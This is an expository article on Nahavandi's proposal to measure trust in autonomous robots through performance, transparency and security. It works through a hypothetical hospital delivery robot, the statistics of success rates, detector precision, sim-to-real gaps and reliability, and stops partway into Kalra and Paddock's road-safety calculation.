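# Measuring trust in autonomous robots through performance, transparency and security vulnerability

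## The proposal to measure trust, and the terms it uses

An autonomous robot carries out all or part of a task with little or no human direction while it works. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse carriers, survey drones and some naval guns. People who supervise these robots or work beside them have to decide how much to depend on them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have long treated that decision as a matter of trust. Engineers tend to ask instead which properties of a robot would justify depending on it, and whether anyone can measure them.

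In *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (2017), Saeid Nahavandi, a robotics researcher at Deakin University in Australia, proposed measuring trust in autonomous robots through three groups of factors: a robot's performance, the transparency of its decision-making, and its security vulnerabilities. The article, published in a magazine for engineers, surveys what the field would need before people could trust robots to run on their own. It reports no experiment. The list and the instruction for using it take up two sentences, so the meaning of the proposal depends a good deal on how one reads them.

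### The robot and the person watching it

Nahavandi divides a robot into three units, following an earlier design for self-driving cars. The sensing and perception unit detects and interprets objects. The control and decision-making unit (the decision unit) uses this information to select an action. The execution unit carries out the action through motors, brakes or grippers. For example, when a driverless car nears a crossing, the sensing and perception unit detects a shape through the cameras and classifies it as a pedestrian, the decision unit selects a lower speed, and the execution unit slows the car with the brakes.

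An error in one unit affects the units that come after it. If the perception software labels the pedestrian a signpost, even a flawless decision unit will choose wrongly, and the brakes will not correct the mistake. An engineer can therefore learn from a success rate for the whole car that something failed, but not where. The division into units also makes one of Nahavandi's choices look too narrow. He asks for transparency only in the decision unit, but a supervisor who wants to know why the car braked will often need to know what its sensors had registered, which the perception unit handles.

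How much a person must trust a robot depends on the person's role. With a human in the loop, the robot works for a while, then waits for a command. Nahavandi's example is the Patriot antimissile system, which can select a target by rules that people have set but does not engage it until an operator confirms. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it, and the person can stop it or let it finish the whole task alone. His example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that searches for, tracks and fires at incoming threats once someone has switched it on, and that gives the supervisor an abort button.

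If the operator is distracted, a Patriot launch is delayed, but the Phalanx fires anyway. Distraction is likely. In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from her office, Mica Endsley, then chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, warned that vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring, and that people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing are slow to notice and diagnose a fault. Because a stop button protects people only if the operator is paying attention, Nahavandi ties his proposal to on-the-loop robots, which he expects to replace the in-the-loop kind.

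### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Nahavandi explains the word "trust" four times, and the explanations do not agree. The first three describe a person's attitude: an operator's willingness to rely on what the system does, a firm belief in someone or something, and the "level of confidence" a person has in an autonomous system, based on what they have observed and expect of it. The fourth describes a property of the robot, its "ability" to perform an activity successfully under conditions of vulnerability and uncertainty.

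He credits the definition in terms of ability to Lee and See (2004), whose *Trust in Automation* reviews research on how people come to depend on machines. But Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. He keeps the uncertainty and vulnerability but replaces the attitude with a capacity of the machine. This small slip probably explains why an article about human confidence lists things to measure in a robot.

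Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour such as letting the robot act or following its advice. They take the distinction from a psychological model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A heavy workload can also change an operator's behaviour without changing their opinion of the machine. Anyone who counts how often a supervisor presses the stop button is therefore measuring reliance, and can infer trust from the count only with some care.

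Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the robot that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Lee and See plot trust against the capability of the automation, which they also label trustworthiness, and call trust calibrated when the two match. In one of their examples of a mismatch, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system too much. They kept relying on it after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the benefit the controllers could have brought. Detecting either mistake requires measuring the machine's capability as well as people's trust in it.

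A single score also cannot capture all the detail in calibration. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust follows the function in use and the moment. A driver might reasonably trust a car to keep its lane on a dry motorway but distrust it at a roundabout in snow. If the manufacturer publishes only one figure, averaged over everything the car does, the driver cannot use it to tell these situations apart, even if it is accurate.

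### The list, and what Nahavandi leaves open

To measure trust, Nahavandi writes, one must check quantitative factors related to the behaviour of the system. They are:

1. performance, a heading under which he puts competence, accuracy, reliability and robustness;
2. transparency, but only that of the decision unit;
3. security vulnerabilities.

He adds that, to quantify the degree of trust, these factors need measuring "in certain and uncertain environments".

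He does not define these terms, so a reader has to rely on ordinary engineering usage. Competence is the ability to complete the assigned task, which testers usually express as a success rate. Accuracy is how close the robot's perceptions, estimates or movements are to the true or intended values. Reliability is the probability that the robot works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, and robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions differ from those it was built or trained for. Transparency is how well a given person can find out what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make the robot misbehave, stop or leak data.

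Every item on the list is a property of the robot, though transparency also depends on who is trying to understand it. Since none of the items is an attitude toward the robot, Nahavandi is, in the terms above, proposing to measure trustworthiness but calling it trust.

More broadly, Nahavandi argues that trusted autonomy depends on three things: the humans who deal with the robot, the robot itself, and the environment in which it has to function. Among the human factors, he stresses culture, profession, age and past experience, and he concludes that the level of trust differs between individuals. But if two supervisors can trust the same robot to different degrees, no set of measurements taken from the robot can equal the trust of both. His list of proposed measurements includes the environment as a condition of testing but leaves out the human, although he remarks elsewhere that driving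 simulators could measure how far people trust an autonomous vehicle before a real drive. Experiments of that kind form a separate line of research.

Parts of the article support a more charitable reading, in which the list answers the question of how much trust a robot deserves. That seems the more useful question for an engineer. Nahavandi reasons that if known inputs lead to the expected results in a test, the human can be confident that the robot works as it should. He also suggests that supervisors might loosen the limits on a robot's behaviour as their confidence grows, provided the loosening matches the robot's verified trustworthiness. He clearly distinguishes confidence from trustworthiness here, and wants people to base their confidence on measured trustworthiness. However, a good test result justifies confidence only if the test resembles the job and the person knows and understands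 the result.

Even so, the list would be hard to apply as it stands, because Nahavandi gives no formulas, weights or thresholds. Accuracy might mean the share of objects a robot classifies correctly or the number of centimetres by which it misses its stopping point, and these need different tests. There is also no way to tell whether excellent performance makes up for poor security. He comes closest to setting a threshold when he says that, for armed robots, even 99% accuracy would not excuse the accidental loss of one human life, but he doesn't say what figure would be high enough.

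He also leaves "certain" undefined. It can reasonably be taken to mean that testers know the relevant conditions and can reproduce them, as on a marked track with fixed lighting and obstacles in recorded positions. An environment is then uncertain if its conditions vary, if the robot can observe only part of it, or if it contains something nobody foresaw. Varying conditions are easier to test than unforeseen events, because testers can change the lighting on purpose but cannot plan a test for an event they have not thought of.

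This distinction is easily confused with the one between conditions inside and outside a robot's operating range. The operating range is the stated set of conditions in which the robot is meant to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. The U.S. Air Force report uses the word "envelope" for much the same idea, and describes automation as brittle if it works well inside its envelope but needs human help with everything else. An environment can be uncertain and still lie inside the operating range. For example, city traffic is unpredictable from minute to minute, but a car sold for city driving has to cope with it.

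Measurements in predictable environments are repeatable and help engineers find which unit is at fault. But Lee and See define trust by reference to uncertainty, and they note, from research on organisations, that it tends to matter less in well-structured and stable settings. A robot's score on a fixed track therefore mainly applies to situations where people have little need for trust. Nahavandi was right to ask for tests in both predictable and uncertain environments, but formal standards have been slow to follow. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, point out that existing standards take little account of uncertainty, and that most conventional engineering processes assume a complete and fixed set of requirements before the system starts work.

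### Where the list came from, and what followed it

Nahavandi's only cited source for his three groups is the 2015 U.S. Air Force report. The report's section on trust has a rather different list, in which Endsley sorts the influences on trust into system, individual and situational factors. The system factors include validity and reliability, the person's impression of that reliability, how recently the system failed, how understandable and predictable it is, its timeliness and its integrity. The individual factors include how well people think they could do the task themselves and how willing they are to trust in general. The situational factors are mostly time pressure, workload and competing tasks. Endsley is explaining why an airman's trust rises and falls, and several of her factors, such as the operator's workload, could not appear in a robot's specification because a manufacturer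 cannot build them in.

Most of the items on Nahavandi's list also appear elsewhere in the report. In her guidelines for trustworthy autonomy, Endsley mentions competence, reliability and robustness together as things designers should improve, omitting only accuracy from that phrase. She also recommends transparency and traceability, so that the system can explain its reasoning concisely, and self-checks for faults and possible cyber breaches. The report also warns that autonomy brings new vulnerabilities to cyber-attack and that its complexity may hide both accidental bugs and planted malware. It acknowledges that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all.

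The report Nahavandi cites does not sort anything into his three groups or call for each group to be turned into a number. Both ideas appear to be his contribution. The report contains design advice and a warning that measurement will be hard, but no measuring method.

He, Gray, Cangelosi and three colleagues (2021) later drew the boundaries differently. They want a trustworthy robot to be safe in uncertain and dynamic surroundings, secure against cyber-threats, healthy (able to tolerate faults), trusted and easy to use, and compliant with law and ethics. Security appears on both lists, and fault tolerance overlaps with reliability and robustness. The most obvious difference is safety, which Nahavandi calls the first priority in his article but leaves off his list. Under his list, a robot could complete every task on time, and count as competent, while injuring bystanders. Anyone who uses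 his three groups has to include safety in the definition of performance, by counting a delivery that hurts someone as a failure. He and colleagues include being trusted among the properties that make a robot trustworthy, which wrongly treats people's attitude toward the robot as a property of the robot itself.

In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues reviewed 128 works and found that there was still no widely accepted set of trustworthiness characteristics, with metrics, for autonomous systems. They did find agreement on the broad themes of dependability, transparency and security, which are close to Nahavandi's three groups. Their own proposal, which they have yet to validate empirically, separates characteristics that concern the system's ability to do what it should from those that concern how well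 people can assess that ability. Performance and security belong to the first group, and transparency belongs to the second. This seems an improvement, because transparency does not make a robot work any better but does give its supervisor a better chance of noticing when it works badly.

### A hospital delivery robot

An invented hospital robot illustrates the terms. It is a wheeled cabinet that carries medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy, laboratory and wards. Its perception unit combines a laser scanner, cameras and wheel sensors. Its decision unit picks a route, gives way to people and chooses when to enter a lift. Its execution unit drives the wheels, applies the brakes and unlocks the drawer for a nurse with the right badge. A supervisor in an office sees the robot's position, camera picture and next stop on a screen, and can halt it with a button. She is on the loop because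 she does not approve each move.

Suppose the manufacturer states an operating range of dry, level floors, corridors at least 1.8 metres wide, and normal lighting by day or night. A closed corridor with three boxes at marked positions, which testers can recreate exactly, would be a certain environment for this robot. The same corridor at visiting time, with wheelchairs, children and a bed parked outside a ward, is an uncertain environment, though still within the operating range. If a burst pipe wet the floor, the robot would be outside that range.

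For this robot, performance covers whether the right drawer reaches the right ward, how precisely the robot stops at the door, how often it breaks down and how it copes with visitors. Transparency covers whether the supervisor can find out why the robot has been standing by the lift for five minutes. Security covers whether a stranger could use the hospital's wireless network to open the drawer or send the robot somewhere else. If the supervisor lets the robot run because her telephone is ringing, she is relying on it, whether or not she trusts it.

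Suppose also that the robot completes 99 of 100 deliveries through the empty corridor at night and 80 of 100 at visiting time. Its average success rate is 89.5%. A supervisor who trusted it to that degree at all hours would trust it too little at night and too much at visiting time, when there are more people for it to run into.

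## Competence and accuracy: whether the robot does the task and gets it right

Nahavandi writes that people can judge how competent a robot is from the outcomes of different tests. The U.S. Defense Science Board had similarly demanded that certification prove a system's "level of competence at mission tasks" as well as its safety, as quoted in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017). Neither text explains how to run such a test. Roboticists usually have the robot attempt a task many times and count the successes.

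Testers have to measure competence and accuracy separately because a robot can have either without the other. A delivery robot can be accurate at every step, from detecting people to following its planned path, and still bring the wrong drawer. Being a few centimetres off may not stop it from completing a delivery, since a corridor leaves room for small errors.

### Competence as a success rate

To get a meaningful success rate, testers have to specify the task, the criterion for success, the starting conditions and the number of trials in advance. For the hospital robot, the task could be to take a drawer from the pharmacy to ward 6. A delivery could count as a success if a nurse on that ward opens the right drawer within 15 minutes and the robot touches nobody on the way. Without the time limit, a delivery that arrived two hours late would also count as a success. The starting conditions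 could be a full battery, a working lift and a robot parked at the pharmacy door.

Good criteria can be so detailed that two people judging the same attempt would rarely disagree. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for comparing learned policies on a cheap robot arm. Engineers train these policies on data instead of programming them by hand. One task is to place an object between two others. The object's centre must end up within 1.75 inches of the line joining the other two, and closer to each of them than they are to each other. The arm must have let go, and the arrangement must last five seconds. The attempt fails if any other object moves more than an inch.

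Suppose the manufacturer improves the hospital robot and tests it on 200 deliveries, of which it completes 188. The observed success rate is 94%, but another 200 deliveries would probably give a slightly different figure. Testers should therefore report a range of true rates that fit the result. Robotics researchers often use the Wilson interval for this, as in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). Write $\hat{p}$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of trials and $p$ for the unknown true rate. The interval contains every $p$ for which

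$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In words, a true rate stays in the running if the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

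For 188 successes in 200 deliveries, the interval is (0.9496 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192, or about 90% to 96.5%. Across many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

A simpler formula, found in many textbooks, puts the observed rate in place of $p$ under the first square root. This formula is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten trials can prove a robot never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result is 72% to 100%. The Wilson interval also works when every trial fails. In *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, three learned policies each failed all 15 real attempts at a task with a hinged chest, so the interval for each policy's true success rate is 0% to 20%.

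Small tests give imprecise estimates of a robot's success rate. According to *RoboLab* (2026), if the true rate is near 50%, ten trials give a margin of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials still leave about 10 points. Comparing two robots takes even more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers can reduce this number by checking the evidence as they go and stopping once it is strong enough. The survey cites one such method that needs up to 32% fewer trials.

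These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often doubtful. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous running can link the results. If the hospital robot makes all 200 deliveries in one week, using one lift with one faulty sensor, the testers learn less than they would from 200 independent deliveries. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects rather than attempts if the claim is that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. Ten attempts with each of five unfamiliar cups are evidence about only five cups.

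Like the robot's earlier average success rate, the combined interval doesn't show how success differs between night and visiting time. Suppose the 188 successes were 99 of 100 deliveries at night and 89 of 100 at visiting time. The interval for visiting time alone is about 81% to 94%, so the true success rate at visiting time could be well below 90%, the lower end of the combined interval.

### Accuracy in each unit

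In the perception unit, testers score detection by comparing the robot's output with labels that people have checked. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the people actually present that the robot detects. Precision is the share of its detections that really are people. With TP for true detections, FN for missed people and FP for false alarms,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

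Engineers can usually raise recall by making the detector report a person on weaker evidence, but this tends to lower precision. Either figure alone is therefore easy to inflate. For example, a detector that reported a person in every frame would have perfect recall.

Testers usually measure localisation by position error, the distance between the robot's estimate of its position and the position given by an independent instrument. The result depends heavily on how they summarise the errors. If the hospital robot is 1 centimetre out at nine doors and 30 centimetres out at the tenth, its median error is 1 centimetre, its mean error is 3.9 centimetres and its largest error is 30 centimetres. A nurse who found the robot blocking the tenth door would care about the largest error.

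For movement, testers measure tracking error, the distance between the path the decision unit ordered and the path the robot drove. They again need an outside instrument. If the robot estimates its position as 10 centimetres to the left of where it really is and then follows its planned path perfectly, its own log will show no tracking error, but it will stop 10 centimetres from the right spot.

The decision unit is harder to score because several routes to a ward may be equally good. Testers can check whether the robot followed particular rules, such as giving way to a bed, but otherwise they tend to judge its choices by how the task turned out. Many learned policies make it even harder to score perception and decisions separately, because they turn camera images directly into movements and produce no list of detected objects to check.

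Testers can sort a robot's failures by kind. Hickok did this by hand for a policy he trained and tested on a real robot arm. When the objects were familiar, 69% of its failures on the spatial tasks were placement errors, in which the arm handled the right object but put it in the wrong place. With unfamiliar kinds of object, 74% were failures to pick out or grasp the right object.

### Why a 99% accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

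Suppose the hospital robot's person detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, meaning it reports a person in 99% of the camera frames that contain one and nobody in 99% of those that do not. Suppose also that only 1 frame in 1,000 contains a person at night.

Of a million frames, 1,000 contain a person, and the detector finds 990 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the 999,000 empty frames, or 9,990 times. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 9%. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 999 times as many empty frames as frames with a person.

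Statisticians call the share of frames that contain a person the base rate. Precision depends on it as follows:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{base rate})}.$$

If half the frames contained a person, as they might at visiting time, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A manufacturer could therefore measure precision correctly in a crowded corridor and publish a figure that would badly mislead the night supervisor. For 90% of its alarms to be correct at night, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

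Overall accuracy, the share of frames the detector gets right, is even less informative here. A program that never reported a person would score 99.9%, higher than the detector's 99%, even though a robot using it would run people over.

This arithmetic supports Nahavandi's remark that 99% accuracy would not be enough for an armed robot. He was discussing weapons that must tell combatants from civilians, and he notes that combatants often disguise themselves. If 1 person in 1,000 in a town were a combatant, and a classifier had the sensitivity and specificity above, about ten of every eleven people it marked as combatants would be civilians. Nahavandi's objection is moral, and he does not do this calculation, but the result shows that a commander would need to know much more than the accuracy figure, including how common combatants are and which kind of error the machine makes.

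In the hospital example, the detector also misses a person in 1% of the frames that contain one. These misses are probably not independent, since someone in a white coat against a white wall may be just as hard to detect in the next frame and the one after. If they were independent, the detector would miss the same person in three consecutive frames only once in a million times, and the robot would nearly always brake in time. Because a miss may instead last several frames, testers should also count how many people the robot missed for long enough to hit them.

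### How researchers test learned policies

The most careful evaluation discussed here is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), which compares two ways to train robot arms. The team trained some policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tuned them on one task at a time. It trained the others from scratch on a single task. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and generally 200 for each combination in simulation.

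The testers in the real trials did not know which policy they were running. For each starting arrangement, they ran every policy once in random order, using an image overlaid on the camera view to return the objects to the same places. These precautions matter because a tester who hopes for a certain result may unintentionally set up an easier scene, and the lighting may change during the day.

Under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned versions of the broadly trained policies were clearly better on two of the three real tasks and three of the 16 simulated tasks already seen in training. They also had clearly higher success rates on two of five harder real tasks, all new to them, and did better when the team pooled the tasks. But on many individual tasks, 50 or 200 trials did not show a clear difference between the two kinds of policy.

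The team also warns against reading much into the absolute success rates. It chose tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, because researchers learn little from a comparison in which every policy succeeds or every policy fails. That makes sense for comparing training methods, but a hospital manager needs to know how often the robot will deliver the medicine, which a comparison with another robot does not show.

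A much larger comparison has the same limitation. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at seven universities compare seven policies, two at a time, without knowing which was which. The evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. A statistical model then turned 612 comparisons into one ranking, allowing for differences in task difficulty. They report that this ranking came closer to one based on running every policy on every task than conventional testing at a single site did. The variety of scenes is an advantage over a few fixed tasks, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough to use.

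### Simulated and real success rates

Real trials are slow, and according to *X2Real* (2026), each one takes up a robot and often a person, who sets up the scene, watches for danger and judges the result. A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight, but this helps only if success in the simulator predicts success on the real robot.

Hickok tested this by running five policies on the same 45 layouts in both settings. He built a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real arm and its surroundings, and matched the positions of the objects on the real table to those in the simulation. Four of the policies had learned from simulated demonstrations of his tasks. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code for planning and placing and uses Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four policies, for grasping. The intervals in the table are calculated from his counts.

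| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Gap in points | 95% Wilson interval, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38/45 (84%) | 29/45 (64%) | 20 | 50–77% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30/45 (67%) | 24/45 (53%) | 13 | 39–67% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25/45 (56%) | 11/45 (24%) | 31 | 14–39% |
| π0.5 | 22/45 (49%) | 8/45 (18%) | 31 | 9–31% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11/45 (24%) | 7/45 (16%) | 9 | 8–29% |

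The policies rank in the same order in both columns, and Hickok concludes that comparisons between policies carry over to the real arm, although the success rates do not. The evidence for the order is weaker than the perfect match suggests, because the last two policies differ by a single success on the real arm, and Hickok's test cannot rule out that the agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 was chance (p = 0.30). The table gives stronger evidence of the broad gap between the top two policies and the other three.

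The success rates are clearly too high in simulation, and the gap varies between policies, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct them. Part of the reason is that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, which made it easier for the arm to knock out of place, and that Hickok had shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulation.

Simulated success is not always an upper bound on real success, although Hickok's suggestion to read it that way may hold for his setup. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies did better on the real robot than in simulation, averaging 50% against 41% and 55% against 43.5%. Those policies had trained only on real data, whereas Hickok's had trained on simulated demonstrations of the tasks. A policy plausibly does better in the kind of world it learned from, but two experiments are too few to establish this. The Toyota team also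 found two tasks on which all its policies did better in reality. One was turning a mug the right way up, probably because the simulator stopped the attempt too soon.

Other simulators are less accurate even at ranking policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real attempts by five policies. The simulators' average Spearman rank correlations with the real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. The real rankings were also uncertain, because they relied on only five attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of scene change. Three successes in five give a Wilson interval of 23% to 88% for the true success rate, though averaging over nine tasks narrows this. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from the real tests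 rather than the simulators.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.96, between simulated and real success at picking up objects, based on 752 real RoboArena tasks. In cluttered scenes, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports 0.79. But correlation does not measure a constant gap between simulated and real success, so it would still be 1 if every policy did exactly 30 points worse in reality.

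A sounder approach is to measure the gap between simulated and real performance and correct for it. Suppose the hospital robot completes 96% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. The testers then repeat 100 of these in the real corridors, and the success rate is 8 percentage points lower than for the same 100 in simulation. Their corrected estimate is 88%, and its uncertainty must include the uncertainty in the 8-point correction. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to get a valid interval from a few real runs and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a similar method that avoids at most a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real outcomes closely agree, and none when they are unrelated.

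### From a score to a claim about competence

A robot may score highly on a task without the ability the task was supposed to require. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five popular benchmarks, including LIBERO, in which a simulated arm follows written instructions. They built a small policy that could not read and gave it the equivalent of a task number in place of each instruction. It still scored between 98.8% and 100% on three of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, within a point of the best published results. LIBERO uses a fixed list of instructions, so the policy only had to learn which movements went with which number. Jiang and colleagues say that other high-scoring policies may well understand instructions, but that the score is not evidence that they do.

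Fixed starting positions can inflate a score in a similar way. Another benchmark, CALVIN, always places certain blocks in the same spots. When Jiang and colleagues moved them to other spots within the range covered in training, the best of three policies completed an average of 3.14 tasks out of five, down from 4.17. A hospital robot tested on the same three wards every time might look competent for the same reason. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) proposes standardising the range of scenes and tasks but drawing the actual ones at random, which makes them much harder to memorise.

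Testers also help the robot in ways that a success rate does not record. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), people reset the scene by hand before every attempt, and the best policy fitted a gear in 25 of 30 attempts. That is a good result for an arm with this help, but a delivery robot has to start its next trip from wherever the last one left it. In *AutoEval* (2025), a second policy resets the scene, software judges success, and a person steps in when something goes wrong. This reduces the labour and would also make it easy to report how often a person had to step in.

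A score can also leave out waiting time. In Hickok's real trials, the arm stood still while the language model computed, and these pauses did not count toward the time limit. The agent's attempts lasted a median of 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5. The agent's higher success rate is valid under Hickok's rules, but a hospital with a 15-minute limit would want to count the pauses.

Unreported trials are a simpler problem. *Physical AI* cites research that found poor reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria and types of failure in robot learning. Suppose the hospital testers actually ran 220 deliveries but excluded 20 failures because a badge reader was malfunctioning. Including those failures would lower the success rate from 94% to 85%. Whether to include them depends on whether the hospital's badge readers also malfunction, and readers can judge that only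 if the testers report the missing trials.

Scorers make mistakes too. The Toyota team had other people recheck about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real-world attempts, and their verdicts on success differed in 2.31% of cases. Scoring errors at that rate hardly matter for a robot that succeeds half the time, but they could outnumber the actual failures of a robot that fails in 1% of deliveries.

Some testers give partial credit. The Toyota team divided its longer tasks into milestones and reported the share completed, which helped to distinguish between policies that rarely finished. On two of the hard tasks, the fine-tuned policy completed part of the work in every attempt, while the policy it was compared with sometimes completed none. Partial credit helps an engineer judge whether a design is improving, but it is much less useful to a patient. If the hospital robot loads the drawer, rides the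 lift, finds the ward and stops at the door, but then fails to unlock, it has passed four of five milestones without delivering anything.

A robot can score well at every stage of a task and still often fail the task as a whole. If each of five stages succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the robot completes the whole task only 77% of the time. For this reason, *DuoBench* reports a pass rate for each stage and identifies the lowest.

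High accuracy in one component does not guarantee that the robot will complete the task. In Hickok's real trials, the language-model agent failed 16 times without ever picking the wrong object, so a test of object recognition alone would have missed these failures. The agent knocked the bin in five of them, disturbed another object in three, and put the right object in the wrong place in six.

The interaction between units can also cause harm that neither would cause alone. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner started to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often the safe choice, so the planner might well have passed a test with correct inputs. Lyons and colleagues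 note that engineers traditionally test each component of critical software in isolation and test the interactions later, as part of the whole system. For a robot that works near people, those later tests should include trials in which the decision unit receives wrong information from the perception unit.

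## Reliability: how often the robot fails over time

A success rate describes single attempts, so it does not show how long a robot will keep working. Reliability measures how often it fails over time. If the hospital robot makes 50 deliveries a day and completes 99% of them, it will fail about every other day.

### From failures to a reliability figure

Testers first have to decide what counts as a failure. For the hospital robot, it could be any event that stops a delivery until a person helps. A five-minute wait for the lift would count only if a porter had to press the button. The hospital might keep a separate count of collisions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the same statistics for failures in general and for dangerous ones. Dangerous failures are usually rarer, which makes claims about them harder to support.

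Suppose the robot fails five times in 1,000 operating hours. Its failure rate, written λ, is 0.005 failures an hour. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is the inverse, 200 hours. Availability is the share of the time for which the robot is fit to work:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{mean repair time}}.$$

If a repair takes two hours on average, the robot's availability is 200/202, or about 99%.

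If the failure rate is constant, the probability of working for a time $t$ without failure is

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This follows from dividing $t$ into $n$ short steps. The chance of a failure in any one step is about $\lambda t/n$, so the chance of completing all of them without a failure is $(1 - \lambda t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the steps get shorter. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot's reliability is $e^{-0.04}$, or about 96%.

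Availability doesn't measure how likely a robot is to finish a shift without failing. A robot that fails every 20 hours on average but restarts in 12 minutes is available 99% of the time, yet it has only a 67% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without failing. The mean time between failures is also easy to misread. A robot with a mean of 200 hours has only a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of running that long without failing.

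The formula assumes that a robot that has run for a year is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This may be roughly true of electronics in the middle of their life, but it is less true of wheels and batteries, which wear out, or of a new robot with a loose cable that comes off in the first week. The formula also assumes that a failure in one hour does not make a failure in the next more likely.

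### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose the manufacturer fixes the faults and runs the robot for another 1,000 hours without a failure. The observed failure rate is now zero, but the true rate may not be. A robot with a true rate of λ has a probability of $e^{-\lambda T}$ of getting through $T$ hours without failing. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run:

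$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

This upper bound accounts for the limited number of operating hours, as the Wilson interval does for the limited number of attempts. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the bound is 0.003 failures an hour, so the robot's reliability over an eight-hour shift is at least $e^{-0.024}$, or about 97.6%. To show 99.9% reliability over a shift, the manufacturer would need about 24,000 hours without a failure, which is nearly three years of continuous running by one robot.

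The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that a robot failing more often than 0.003 times an hour would have less than a 5% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the true rate is below 0.003, because that probability also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to about 6.3/T. A manufacturer might be tempted to restart the test after each failure and report only the failure-free run. If the true rate was 0.003 failures per hour and the repairs made no difference, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one failure-free run of 1,000 hours. Readers therefore need to know about the abandoned runs too.

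### Kalra and Paddock's calculation for deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

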